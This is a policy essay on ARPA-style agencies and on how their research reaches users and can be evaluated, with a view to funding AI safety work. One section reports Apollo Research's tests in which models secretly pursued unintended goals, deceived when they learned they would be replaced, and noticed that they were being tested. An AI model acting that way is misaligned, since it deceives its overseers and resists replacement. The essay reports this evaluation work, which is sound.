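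DARPA's concern about reviews was reasonable, because its own reviews had slowed its spending under Tony Tether. The agency also says it doesn't aim for a 100% transition rate, because a rate that high would mean it wasn't taking risks. That is a good reason to accept a low rate, but it doesn't justify failing to measure the rate.

GAO does not appear to have audited DARPA's transitions again. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) covers the Pentagon office that oversees DARPA and shows that the records problem persists. In 2022 the Pentagon broadened its definition of transition to include technology that goes to industry or to another government agency. In 2024 it set up a group to track transitions, but the group was still developing its work in August 2025, almost ten years after the DARPA audit.

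The 2026 audit gives rates for three programs that build military prototypes. In fiscal 2023, 42 of their 50 projects (84%) moved into an established military program, and in fiscal 2024, 11 of 14 did (79%). DARPA shouldn't expect similar figures, because the prototype projects start much closer to use. In the largest of the three programs, the armed forces typically pay at least half the cost, so they have already decided they want the result. A manager can use the same test on a smaller scale by asking a possible user to contribute staff time, such as an engineer for a month, since a user who refuses probably won't adopt the tool either.

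### HACMS: a helicopter that hackers could not take over

Formally verified software is a good case for studying what happens after a technical success. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) ran from 2012 to 2017 and aimed to build vehicle software that a remote attacker could not exploit. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) is an insider account, since Kathleen Fisher created the program and her coauthors worked at DARPA.

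The program assumed that attackers knew everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but had no physical access to it. The researchers worked on pairs of vehicles. One pair was an ordinary small quadcopter, whose design was open to everyone in the program, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots, which only researchers with ties to the company could work on. The teams developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's researchers then applied them to the helicopter, so a possible user learned the methods during the research.

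A team of professional hackers attacked the vehicles at the start and at the end of each 18-month phase:

| Stage | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Six weeks with the original vehicles, their documents and source code | Serious weaknesses in every vehicle |
| Phase 1 | Six weeks with full knowledge of the rewritten quadcopter | No successful attack |
| Phase 2 | Six weeks, plus full control of one section of the on-board software | No escape from that section and no effect on flight |
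| Phase 3 | Malicious software planted by a maintenance worker or hidden in a camera | The helicopter stayed inside its permitted area |

At the start, the hackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. The researchers then rewrote most of its software, about 80,000 lines in all. They proved that common attacks on a computer's memory would fail, that the quadcopter would discard any message without valid credentials, and that it would act on every valid message it received. The new version had nearly all the original's functions, though only about 80% of its satellite navigation.

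Phase 2 was a more realistic test, because nobody replaces all the software in a vehicle. The researchers added an unverified camera program and used seL4, the verified operating system core, to isolate it from the flight controls. They then gave the hackers control of the camera's section. In one test, the hackers destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was in the air, but it kept flying normally. The helicopter's test flights took place 18 months earlier than planned, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

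In the last phase, DARPA looked for users. The researchers studied how their methods could help military ground robots, driverless trucks, ship controls, weapons and satellites. Every study produced a report, and some included a demonstration. Fisher and colleagues hoped that the armed forces would start to require proofs in their contracts, and that companies would then learn the methods and use them in civilian products such as insulin pumps.

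### Why proofs did not become standard practice

Nine years after HACMS ended, Nora Ammann, then director of Safeguarded AI, wrote in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that formal methods were still a tool for specialists because they took so much time and expertise. The example was seL4, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify. Fisher and colleagues put the total at 22 person-years: two to design and write the code, 11 to prove it correct, and nine to improve the tools.

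At 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, proving a million lines of code correct would take about 2,900 person-years. The Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, has more than 30 million lines and would take about 87,000 person-years. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods, so all of them together would need more than 17 years. This exaggerates the problem, because later projects can reuse tools and only the most critical code needs a full proof. Even so, few companies could have considered a full proof at that rate.

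A proof has to be updated whenever the code changes, and the seL4 proof was about 480,000 lines long. Verified software also tends to run more slowly. The most important operation in seL4 took 227 processor cycles, about 10% more than the 206 in a similar unverified system.

Companies might have accepted these costs if insecure software had cost them more. Fisher and colleagues note that society has not traditionally held software authors responsible for flaws in their code, and that verification might become a good investment if it did. GAO considered demand the most important factor, and HACMS couldn't create demand by succeeding in every test.

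Weaker verification methods spread faster. Facebook's Infer tool proves only that code is free of two kinds of error. It checks a change in less than ten minutes, and programmers must fix what it finds before submitting the change. An Amazon engineer promoting a related method to colleagues avoided its technical name and called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code", which helped it catch on. Alignment researchers could learn from both examples. A modest check that runs automatically on every new version of a model may prevent more harm than a thorough audit that only its inventors can run.

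The seL4 kernel itself survived. Its supporters set up a foundation in 2020 to look after it, so it no longer depends on one research program. DARPA has also continued to fund formal verification through its PROVERS program.

AI may remove much of the work of proving software correct. Ammann reports that a team working on the proof language Lean used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity teams hope to take advantage of this. Making proofs easier doesn't create demand for verified software, though, so ARIA asks the teams how their software will reach users and introduces them to companies that run critical infrastructure.

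### GARD and the software it left behind

Another DARPA program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), dealt with adversarial inputs, which are images or other data altered to fool an AI system. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make a system misread it. GARD ran from about 2020 to 2024, and its researchers published tools that anyone could use to attack and defend their own systems.

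The best known is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defenses. IBM released it in 2018, before GARD began, and passed it to a foundation for open-source AI software in 2020. DARPA funding helped IBM extend it. Its developers were still releasing new versions in 2025, and Dioptra, NIST's system for testing AI, can run its attacks.

Armory, which the contractor Two Six Technologies built to run GARD's own evaluations, has far fewer followers than the toolbox on the code-hosting site GitHub. The toolbox had an owner and users before DARPA got involved, whereas Armory's main user was the program itself. In 2024 DARPA passed GARD's results to the Pentagon's AI office, but that doesn't mean the office uses them.

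The field's focus also changed. GARD worked largely on image recognition systems, but by the time it ended, most people worried about attacks on AI were thinking of language models, which attackers can manipulate with ordinary sentences. Maintenance alone would not have kept GARD's tools relevant. An AI safety program should leave behind both the code for a tool and a team that can extend it to new kinds of model.

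### Advisers, founders and partners

ARPA-E employs technology-to-market advisers, who work with its program directors and research teams to find a route to commercial use. The Department of Energy (2025) reports that many former projects have received further funding from investors, states or federal programs. In the agency's early years, advisers and directors also had to answer this question about each technology: "tell me how your story will end and how will you get there?"

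E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* reports that ARPA-E had spent more than $4.2bn on over 1,700 projects, which led to at least 173 companies that raised $15.2bn from private investors. The AAU (2026), an association of research universities that supports ARPA-E's funding, adds 468 technology licenses and 36 companies that were acquired or went public. These figures don't show how much of the $15.2bn investors would have provided anyway, and a few large successes could account for most of it.

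The National Academies' *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* offers a better comparison. Companies that won an award went on to gain more patents and follow-on funding than rejected applicants. Some of this difference may reflect ARPA-E's ability to pick good companies. Investors may also treat an award as a recommendation, which Bonvillian and Van Atta call a "halo effect". The comparison doesn't separate the value of having an adviser from the value of winning an award.

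ARPA-E also makes larger follow-on awards, through its SCALEUP scheme, to help earlier winners start manufacturing. One of them, worth nearly $20m, went to Natron Energy in 2020 for sodium-ion batteries. Natron opened a factory in Michigan in 2024 but closed down in September 2025, after failing to raise enough money to keep going until it had enough customers. One failure doesn't show that such awards are a mistake, but it does show that an agency can help a technology get from the laboratory to the factory and the company making it can still fail.

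DARPA's Embedded Entrepreneurship Initiative gives research teams about $250,000 each on average to employ someone with business experience for a year or two, and introduces the teams to investors. This help is needed because few researchers know how to sell a product. But DARPA selects promising teams, so the money they raise later isn't good evidence that the scheme works. DARPA could test the scheme by choosing at random among equally qualified teams.

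ARIA pays outside organizations, called Activation Partners, to do similar work. According to ARIA, there were nine in the first group:

- Fifty Years, an investment firm, had trained 86 scientists and engineers, who started 26 companies and raised more than £7.5m.
- Amodo Design, an engineering company, was helping more than 55 research teams build equipment, and had shortened some of their timetables by up to a year.
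- Pillar VC, another investment firm, placed 18 AI researchers in British laboratories, chosen from more than 600 applicants.
- Convergent Research, which sets up focused research organizations, received more than 90 proposals and selected two teams.

These are early results that ARIA reported about its own partners, and they measure activity more than use. The 26 companies had raised about £290,000 each, enough to fund a small team for perhaps a year. ARIA is recruiting a Chief Translation Officer to work on getting results used, so it seems to regard the problem as unsolved.

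Most of these schemes assume a result will become a company, which is unlikely for a tool that detects hidden behavior. Amodo and Convergent Research are more useful models for alignment. A program could employ a few software engineers to turn its teams' code into tools that outsiders can run, as Amodo does with equipment. It could also pay a nonprofit to maintain the tools for five years.

### Who takes over an alignment result?

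Frontier labs are the obvious users, because they train the models. A lab will want to see that a method works on its newest model, that it beats the simplest alternative, and that one of the lab's own engineers can run it. The lab will care just as much about how heavily the method burdens its service. If a monitor wrongly interrupts 0.5% of harmless conversations, a service with 100 million harmless conversations a day will interrupt 500,000 of them.

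In early 2025, Anthropic published results for classifiers, smaller models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. The classifiers cut the success rate of a set of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but they also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by almost 24%. An outside team with a competing method would have to do better on at least one of these measures.

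A lab can have good reasons not to adopt a new safety method. The method may require a change to a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, or it may have worked only on models that are two years old. Testing it may also mean showing outsiders how the company trains its models. Other reasons are less respectable, such as avoiding a record of problems that a court or regulator could demand, or fearing that a delayed release will lose customers to a rival that didn't look for problems. A program manager can address technical objections by paying for more tests, but evidence will not be enough to overcome commercial ones. Somebody outside the lab has to require the test or reward it.

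Government institutes such as AISI are the easiest users to reach, since they want better tests and don't lose sales when a model fails one. They have only a short time with each model before its release, so a test that takes a month is too slow for them. They also need to know a test's error rates. A program can make adoption much easier by writing its tests for Inspect, the open-source software for evaluating models that AISI published in 2024.

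An institute can also pass results on to a lab. In 2025 Anthropic described how AISI and its American counterpart had tested early versions of Anthropic's classifiers. One attack method the government testers found was serious enough that the company redesigned part of the system instead of patching it.

Regulators need a test that gives the same answer whoever runs it and that would survive a challenge in court. A program's published results are rarely enough, because a regulator also needs a written procedure and a threshold for failure. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardized methods that reflect the state of the art, so a well-documented method could become part of what the law expects. But writing a standard can take years, and the models will have changed by then.

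Insurers would pay for a method that predicts losses. If a company wants cover for a $10m loss that has a 1% chance of happening each year, the insurer's expected cost is $100,000 a year. A safety test that halved the chance would save the insurer $50,000 a year, and it could offer a discount to customers who used the test. But nobody has enough claims to know whether the chance is 1% or 5%, or whether the test reduces it. Some insurers are withdrawing instead. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. A program could help by publishing data on how often systems fail with and without a safeguard. Insurance is much less useful for a catastrophe, since no insurer could cover the losses.

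People who defend software are good users for verified code and for tools that find and repair flaws. They include security teams at hospitals and power companies, and volunteers who maintain open-source software. They need tools that fit the way they already work and raise few false alarms, and they need somebody to call when a tool breaks. Volunteers may decline even a free tool if it sends them more warnings than they can read. Because of these needs, the AI Cyber Challenge set aside money for finalists to put their systems into real software.

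### How outside tests for scheming reached the labs

The work of Apollo Research, a British evaluation group, is a documented example of AI labs using outside safety research. In December 2024 Apollo published tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal that its developers or users didn't intend. The researchers gave models a goal and put them in situations where deception would help, for example by letting a model discover that somebody planned to replace it. Five of the six models tested schemed in at least one situation. OpenAI had let Apollo test its o1 model before release, and reported the results in its safety document for the model.

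Anthropic also used Apollo's tests. In spring 2025 Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed the behavior largely to the early version's excessive obedience to its instructions, and reduced this obedience before releasing the model. Anthropic also published Apollo's advice.

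OpenAI then worked with Apollo on a remedy, training o3 and o4-mini to read a set of rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. In results published in September 2025, the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, so the improvement in real use was probably smaller.

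Apollo's tests were easy to adopt. A lab could run them on a finished model without changing how it trained the model, and the tests addressed a question that came up before every release. Labs could include the results in the safety documents they already published. The training method is harder to adopt, and OpenAI tested it as an experiment rather than announcing it as a standard part of its training.

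Apollo did this without an ARPA-style program, but a program manager could copy its approach. Before choosing any teams, the manager could ask each lab's release team which decision it finds hardest and what evidence would change its mind, then include that evidence in the program's final test. The manager should also ask each lab to name an engineer who will try the tools every few months. If no lab will, the manager still has several years to find another user or build the program around a government tester.

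## Judging whether an ARPA-style agency has worked

An agency whose results are used may still have been a poor use of public money, because another funder might have produced the same results for less. To judge an ARPA-style agency, an evaluator has to find out what it achieved and estimate what would have happened without it, and both are unusually hard when the agency funds projects that are unlikely to succeed.

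### Waiting for one success in twenty

Suppose one project in 20 becomes a major success and the rest achieve little. An agency that funds 20 such projects has a 36% chance of no major success (0.95²⁰), even if its managers run every project perfectly. An agency half as good, with one success in 40, has a 60% chance of none. Whether an agency has had no successes or one is therefore only weak evidence of how well it is managed. With 440 projects, the better agency would expect 22 successes and the worse one 11, so an evaluator could tell them apart.

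But the evaluator might have to wait decades. The National Academies illustrate this with the history of information storage. Magnetic tape and disks each took more than 40 years to offer more storage per dollar than printed paper, and punch cards never did. Disks seemed close to overtaking paper in about 1970, but then improved only modestly for 15 years. Ilan Gur, ARIA's founding chief executive, told MPs that DARPA funded research on mRNA for a few years before anyone had evidence that it could help the immune system, and that the research became valuable only in the pandemic, about a decade after it began (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee).

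Supporters of the model usually point to the internet, GPS and stealth aircraft, all of which DARPA highlighted in a report it commissioned for its own 50th anniversary. Anyone who traces famous inventions back will find a funder behind each one, but working out a funder's success rate requires a list of everything it tried.

As DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar told the National Academies that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" at an agency like hers. Azoulay and colleagues agree that, before Congress has to decide on an agency's budget, nobody can measure how often the agency finds one-in-a-thousand ideas. They still consider evaluation essential, and some of them have done much of it.

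### The 2017 assessment of ARPA-E

Congress required ARPA-E to commission an outside assessment, and the Department of Energy and the Sloan Foundation paid for it. The assessment committee interviewed staff, studied individual projects and had consultants analyze the agency's records from its first six years.

One analysis compared ARPA-E's awards with those of two other parts of the Department of Energy. The Office of Science mostly funds basic research, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE) funds applied research.

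| Measure | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one publication | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Money awarded for each patent | $8.2m | $18.1m | $28.4m |

ARPA-E's awards were larger than the Office of Science's and lasted slightly longer. After adjustment for these differences, ARPA-E and Office of Science awards led to publications at the same rate, but ARPA-E's still led to more than EERE's. ARPA-E's awards also led to more patents than either office's, although the Office of Science doesn't aim to produce patents.

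These figures were early, since ARPA-E's projects took four years on average to produce a patent and most had not been running that long. ITIF (2018), a Washington think tank, later reported an average of 0.52 patents and 2.42 publications per project. The earlier figure of $8.2m per patent implies about 0.28 patents per project at ARPA-E's average award of $2.3m, so the number of patents per project may have nearly doubled within a few years, if the two samples are comparable.

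The committee learned things from its case studies that it would have missed by counting patents. SWITCHES, a program on power transistors made from materials other than silicon, impressed the committee with the choice of projects and the willingness to cancel two of the 14 within two years. But almost none of the major chipmakers had joined, so there might be nobody to manufacture a successful transistor.

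The assessment could not show that ARPA-E had transformed anything after six years, and the committee had not expected it to. It also could not show what the teams would have done without ARPA-E's money. Perhaps the agency attracted inventive people who would have patented just as much with money from EERE. The committee credited ARPA-E's culture, its empowered program directors and its active management, but added that having these features "does not ensure success".

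The assessment's independence was also limited. Two of the four researchers who wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay and Fuchs, sat on the committee, and the other two, Goldstein and Kearney, were its consultants. Pradeep Khosla, who co-edited the assessment, had been a DARPA program manager. A small group of people working from one agency's records therefore produced much of the published evidence on the model. Goldstein's next study suggests the group was willing to publish less flattering results.

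### Start-ups that won awards and start-ups that lost

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 25 young companies that received ARPA-E awards in 2010 and compared them with companies ARPA-E had turned down, companies with EERE awards, and other clean-technology start-ups of the same age. The data covered 1,287 companies in all.

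The 25 winners were already stronger than the rejected companies before they won. Of the winners, 56% had raised venture capital and 56% had filed a patent, while 18% of the rejected companies had private funding and 38% had a patent. The researchers therefore adjusted for earlier patents and funding, as well as each company's age and type of technology.

After adjustment, ARPA-E's companies filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies from 2011 to 2014. A comparison with closely matched companies gave a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. Neither the companies that ARPA-E rejected nor those with EERE awards had a clear advantage over other start-ups. The extra patents therefore don't seem to come from public money alone, or from the type of company that applies to ARPA-E.

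The business results were less impressive. ARPA-E's companies were no more likely than similar ones to survive to 2019, be acquired or go public. More of them raised venture capital after 2010 (52%, against 40% of other start-ups), but the difference was not statistically significant after the adjustment. With only 25 companies, these results don't show that the awards made no difference. The estimate for venture capital ranged from 0.7 to 5.1 times as much as similar companies.

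The companies that ARPA-E rejected raised about a tenth as much venture capital as other start-ups, and fewer of them survived. In a University of Cambridge announcement, Goldstein suggested that ARPA-E helps start-ups with riskier technology do as well as the rest. On this reading, companies that apply to ARPA-E have harder businesses to build, and an award makes up for the difficulty.

There are at least two other explanations. ARPA-E's directors may have picked the better companies, using information the researchers couldn't see, such as the quality of the proposal. The rejected group was also unusual. ARPA-E doesn't normally name rejected applicants, so the researchers used a list of 100 unfunded projects that the agency had posted online. The list covered 18% of rejected applications, all from applicants who had agreed to publish a description of their technology to help them make useful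 connections. ARPA-E had judged them promising, but a company that already had an investor had less reason to advertise. Some of the rejected companies' poor results may therefore reflect who agreed to join the list.

Even the doubling in patents may be partly a matter of emphasis. ARPA-E celebrates patents, and its directors can press teams to file them.

ITIF (2017) was more favorable, finding that ARPA-E's companies raise more private capital than other clean-energy start-ups and are especially likely to be among the top 10% of fundraisers. The two results may differ because Goldstein and colleagues controlled for money that companies had raised before the award. But the top 10% is the right group to examine if a few large successes account for most of the value.

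Goldstein and colleagues say that without random assignment they can't separate the effect of an award from ARPA-E's skill at choosing recipients. If its directors can pick future inventors better than investors can, that is a useful result, but it would support giving managers freedom to choose projects, not the quarterly reviews that follow an award.

### What outsiders can learn about DARPA and IARPA

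Researchers know less about DARPA than about ARPA-E, although DARPA is ten times larger and fifty years older. As of 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academics, Roland and Shiman, who had gained access to DARPA's internal archives, and DARPA restricted even their access. Other researchers have relied on interviews, contract data and career histories pieced together from public sources.

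Colatat (2015) used records of inventions at MIT and found that researchers funded by DARPA were more likely to work with new collaborators than those funded by other agencies. This supports Fuchs's view that program managers mainly influence who works with whom, but it doesn't show whether the new partnerships produced better technology.

In 2015, government auditors couldn't determine how often DARPA's results reached users, and the 2025 draft by Ebrahimi and colleagues covers only whether managers favor their former employers. Nobody outside DARPA can calculate its success rate, and DARPA may not be able to either.

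IARPA's individual programs are easier to judge because it pays separate teams to test them. Outsiders can see from the test results that ACE succeeded and TrojAI fell short. But IARPA's total budget is secret and its users are intelligence agencies, so outsiders can't tell whether its successes justify its cost. No public evaluation of the agency as a whole seems to exist.

### Good managers, or a rich customer?

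Skeptics think DARPA's reputation owes more to its circumstances than to its managers. The United States spent heavily on defense research during the Cold War, and the armed forces bought early versions of new technology that no company would have paid for. With that much money and a guaranteed customer, many kinds of management might have produced an impressive list of inventions.

Some of what people credit to DARPA had little to do with program managers' judgment. In 1987, 14 American chip companies set up a joint venture called SEMATECH to compete with Japan, and the government contributed $100m a year for five years through DARPA. The contribution was an industrial subsidy that another agency could have paid.

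The British research-policy scholar James Wilsdon has similarly criticized ARIA as "a particular institutional model, imported from the US in the late '60s". *ARIA: The UK's Dubious 'Deeptech' Agency* (ETC Group, 2026) quotes him and adds that ARIA has no military buyer and has to attract venture capital instead.

Failed copies of DARPA don't settle whether the model works, because they lacked both independence and money. The Department of Homeland Security's version had $38m in fiscal 2007, compared with DARPA's $3.1bn, and the department controlled it closely and mostly limited it to conventional projects. The Department of Energy ran a small office for unusual ideas from 1977 to 2000, on about $10m a year in the mid-1990s. According to the National Academies' *Overview of ARPA-E*, the office was firmly part of the department's hierarchy and never produced a transformational result. Supporters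 of the model blame the lack of independence, but skeptics can just as easily blame the lack of money.

ARPA-E is a better test because it has independence and a reasonable budget but no military buyer. Its start-ups had twice the patents but no clear advantage in business. This is roughly what one would expect if good managers help people invent things and a large customer helps the inventions spread. But the result covers only 25 companies, which entered a market that venture capitalists had recently abandoned.

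DARPA's defenders usually answer the skeptics by pointing to its continuing influence on computing, where the military is now a minor customer. A comparison with the research laboratories of the Army, Navy and Air Force would be a stronger reply, because they had the same customer and also benefited from Cold War spending. If DARPA produced more per dollar, its management would deserve some credit. Nobody seems to have made this comparison using complete lists of projects.

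The skeptics are probably right about adoption, but the evidence on invention mildly favors the ARPA model. The difference matters a lot for AI safety because no government buys AI safety tools on the scale that the Pentagon buys weapons. An ARPA-style program could invent more than an ordinary funder and still have no more effect on how companies train their models.

### What ARIA counts

ARIA writes that it will measure its success by the lives, industries and communities that its work transforms. Its three objectives for 2025–26 were about something else: launching programs, setting up active management and running its operations well. It reported that:

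- It opened calls for eight new programs, one more than its target.
- Six of the eight met its target for gender diversity in the discovery stage, and three met the target for geographical spread.
- It signed new research agreements worth £221m.
- It received a clean audit opinion and paid its teams promptly.

These are reasonable things to measure in an agency's third year, and ARIA reports some of its shortfalls. But it could meet every target even if it funded the wrong research, as long as it did so efficiently.

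When ARIA does claim to have made a difference, it tends to rely on its own estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Kathleen Fisher, its chief executive, writes that one team went from an idea to a working battery for Arctic observation in three months, compared with up to four years under traditional funding. She calls this a tenfold saving, but four years is sixteen times as long as three months, so the comparison seems to be a rough guess. ARIA could replace the guess by recording how long similar work takes at other British funders.

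Gur told MPs about "early signs" of success, such as new companies, new research communities and scientists moving to Britain. He also said that ARIA was closing two of Suraj Bramhavar's projects. Bramhavar, the first director to launch a program, had concluded within six months that they were not what he had expected. The closures are good evidence that ARIA can stop weak projects, and they are easier to verify than a claim about a future industry.

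At the same hearing, Matt Clifford, then ARIA's chair, described a much more demanding standard. He said ARIA should not start a program unless its success would justify the whole agency even if every other program failed. This is a sensible test for choosing programs but a poor one for judging ARIA afterward. If each of its 15 programs had an independent 5% chance of a success that large, ARIA would have a 46% chance of none. One enormous success would also be little evidence of how well ARIA had run the other 14.

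### ARIA's critics

In March 2026, the ETC Group, a small organization that campaigns against corporate control of technology, published the most detailed attack on ARIA. It argues that ARIA escapes normal scrutiny. Besides the freedom-of-information exemption that MPs have questioned, it cites a report in *The Times* that the government cannot review ARIA for ten years, and notes that ARIA's ethics committee met only once in the agency's first two years. It also objects to the business interests of ARIA's leaders, particularly Clifford, who kept stakes in hundreds of companies through his investment firm. Clifford's job at Anthropic ended his time as chair six months after the group published its criticism.

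The group also questions how much of the research ARIA funds depends on its money. ARIA is supposed to fund work that nobody else will, but the group finds that many of its subjects, such as robotics, AI and synthetic biology, also attract venture capital. It says that several recipients in the climate cooling program already had money from private foundations, and that some of the experiments had already begun. If so, ARIA may be paying for research that would have happened anyway. But the group also notes that ARIA's £56.8m is by far the largest sum any government has committed to climate cooling research, so without it much of the work would probably have been smaller.

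The ETC Group opposes some of this research altogether, and its claims about ARIA's motives, such as that the agency exists partly to please Silicon Valley investors, go well beyond its evidence. Its points about scrutiny are stronger. Ten years without a review may be reasonable for an agency whose results take decades, but ARIA's budget is due to reach £400m a year by 2029–30. If nobody collects good data in the meantime, the reviewers in the 2030s will have to rely on anecdotes.

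The group also names Agent Orange, the toxic defoliant used in Vietnam, among the technologies DARPA supported, but lists of DARPA's successes leave it out. An evaluation that counts only benefits would similarly miss the harm if an AI safety program helped companies build dangerous systems sooner.

### Building the evaluation in before the first award

An AI safety program could avoid many of these problems if the agency hired an evaluator before choosing any teams. The evaluator should not report to the program manager or work at a lab that might use the results. On a £50m program, 2% of the budget would provide £1m for evaluation.

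**Predictions.** Before the awards, the manager and about ten outsiders, including some skeptics, would each give probabilities for perhaps 20 dated statements. In a program on hidden behavior in AI models, two of them might be:

- By the end of year three, a frontier lab will have used one of the program's detectors before releasing a model.
- By the same date, somebody outside the program will have published a detector that does as well on the program's hidden test.

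The evaluator would keep the predictions sealed and score them later with the Brier score, which IARPA used in its ACE forecasting program. If the program manager does no better than the outsiders, that is some evidence against relying on one expert's judgment. Written predictions also make it harder for people to claim afterward that whatever happened was the goal.

**Rejected applicants.** The evaluator would compare the winners with the teams that came closest to winning, and pay both groups a small fee for an annual report on their work. ARPA-E's first call drew 3,700 concept papers and 334 full applications for 37 awards, so an agency can have plenty of rejected teams to study. The application form should ask for permission to follow up whether or not the team wins, so that the evaluator doesn't have to depend on volunteers.

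One program has too few teams to compare funded and rejected applicants reliably. Suppose four of eight funded teams produce a useful result, and two of eight rejected teams do. If the award made no difference and every team had the same chance, a gap at least that large in the program's favor would still appear about 22% of the time. With 40 teams in each group and the same proportions, it would appear less than 2% of the time. The agency should therefore use the same definitions in five or more programs and combine the results.

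Choosing some awards at random would make the comparison much more convincing. The manager could pick the five proposals that matter most to the program, then name six others of similar quality and let a lottery choose three of them. The manager would lose little authority, and the lottery would remove the doubt about selection that Goldstein and colleagues could not resolve. But it would measure the effect of an award only on borderline teams, and the manager may add the most value by working closely with the best ones.

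Rejected teams may also benefit from the program. If it publishes a good test that everybody uses, funded and rejected teams will both improve, and comparing them will make the program look useless. The evaluator has to judge the value of shared tests separately, by finding out who uses them.

**Use by labs and governments.** Downloads and citations are easy to collect but don't show that anyone relied on a tool. A better scale would record whether an organization tried the tool once, ran it routinely, or changed a decision because of it. The evaluator should confirm this with the people who release models or test them for governments, in confidence if necessary. The scale should also count uses that led to bad decisions, such as a lab releasing a model because a faulty detector had found nothing wrong.

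Somebody else would eventually have developed most useful tools without the program, so a program usually deserves credit for producing a result sooner. If a program delivers a detector in month 30 and the evaluator estimates that a lab would have published an equally good one in month 36, the program gained six months. Six months could matter a great deal, because AI time horizons roughly triple in that time at METR's estimated rate. If the lab would have built the detector but kept it private, the program's contribution is that regulators and other companies can use it.

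The evaluator can base the estimate on predictions made at the start, progress by labs and rejected teams, and an annual test of whether a new general-purpose model can do the same job. The evaluator should give a range, such as three to 18 months, because the estimate will never be exact. ARIA based its decision to cancel the £18m machine learning call in Safeguarded AI on an informal version of this estimate.

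The evaluator should also ask people who oppose the program what harm it has done, and estimate how much its results sped up progress in AI capabilities. The agency should then publish the full evaluation, except for details that would help an attacker.

Azoulay and colleagues add that an agency can experiment on itself, for example by varying how often managers review projects or how long managers serve. These experiments are cheap, but few agencies have enough programs to learn from them quickly.

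### What three years could show

Three years is long enough to see how well an agency does its job. By then an evaluator should know whether the teams met the targets on hidden tests, whether the manager stopped weak projects, how accurate the early predictions were, and whether anyone outside the program has tried the tools. The evaluator could also tell whether general-purpose models have made any of the work unnecessary.

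It is too soon to know whether the tools prevented a serious accident, and nobody may ever know, because an accident that didn't happen leaves no record. Nobody can confirm that a method will work on much more capable models until those models exist. The comparison with rejected applicants will still be weak, because some winners will have only just published.

An evaluator learns more from success after three years than from failure. Suppose a well-run program has a 40% chance of producing a tool that a frontier lab routinely uses within three years, a badly run program has a 15% chance, and the evaluator initially considers the two equally likely. If a lab does use a tool, the chance that the program was well run rises from 50% to 73%. If no lab does, it falls only to 41%, so a minister who closed the program for that reason alone would often be closing a well-run one.

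Missing records are a good reason to intervene. If nobody can say what the program predicted, which projects it ended or why, a review in year ten will be no more informative than one in year three. The manager will probably have left by year ten, and Azoulay and colleagues note that a program's failure doesn't necessarily affect its manager's next job. Before the manager leaves, the agency should therefore decide who will answer for the results.
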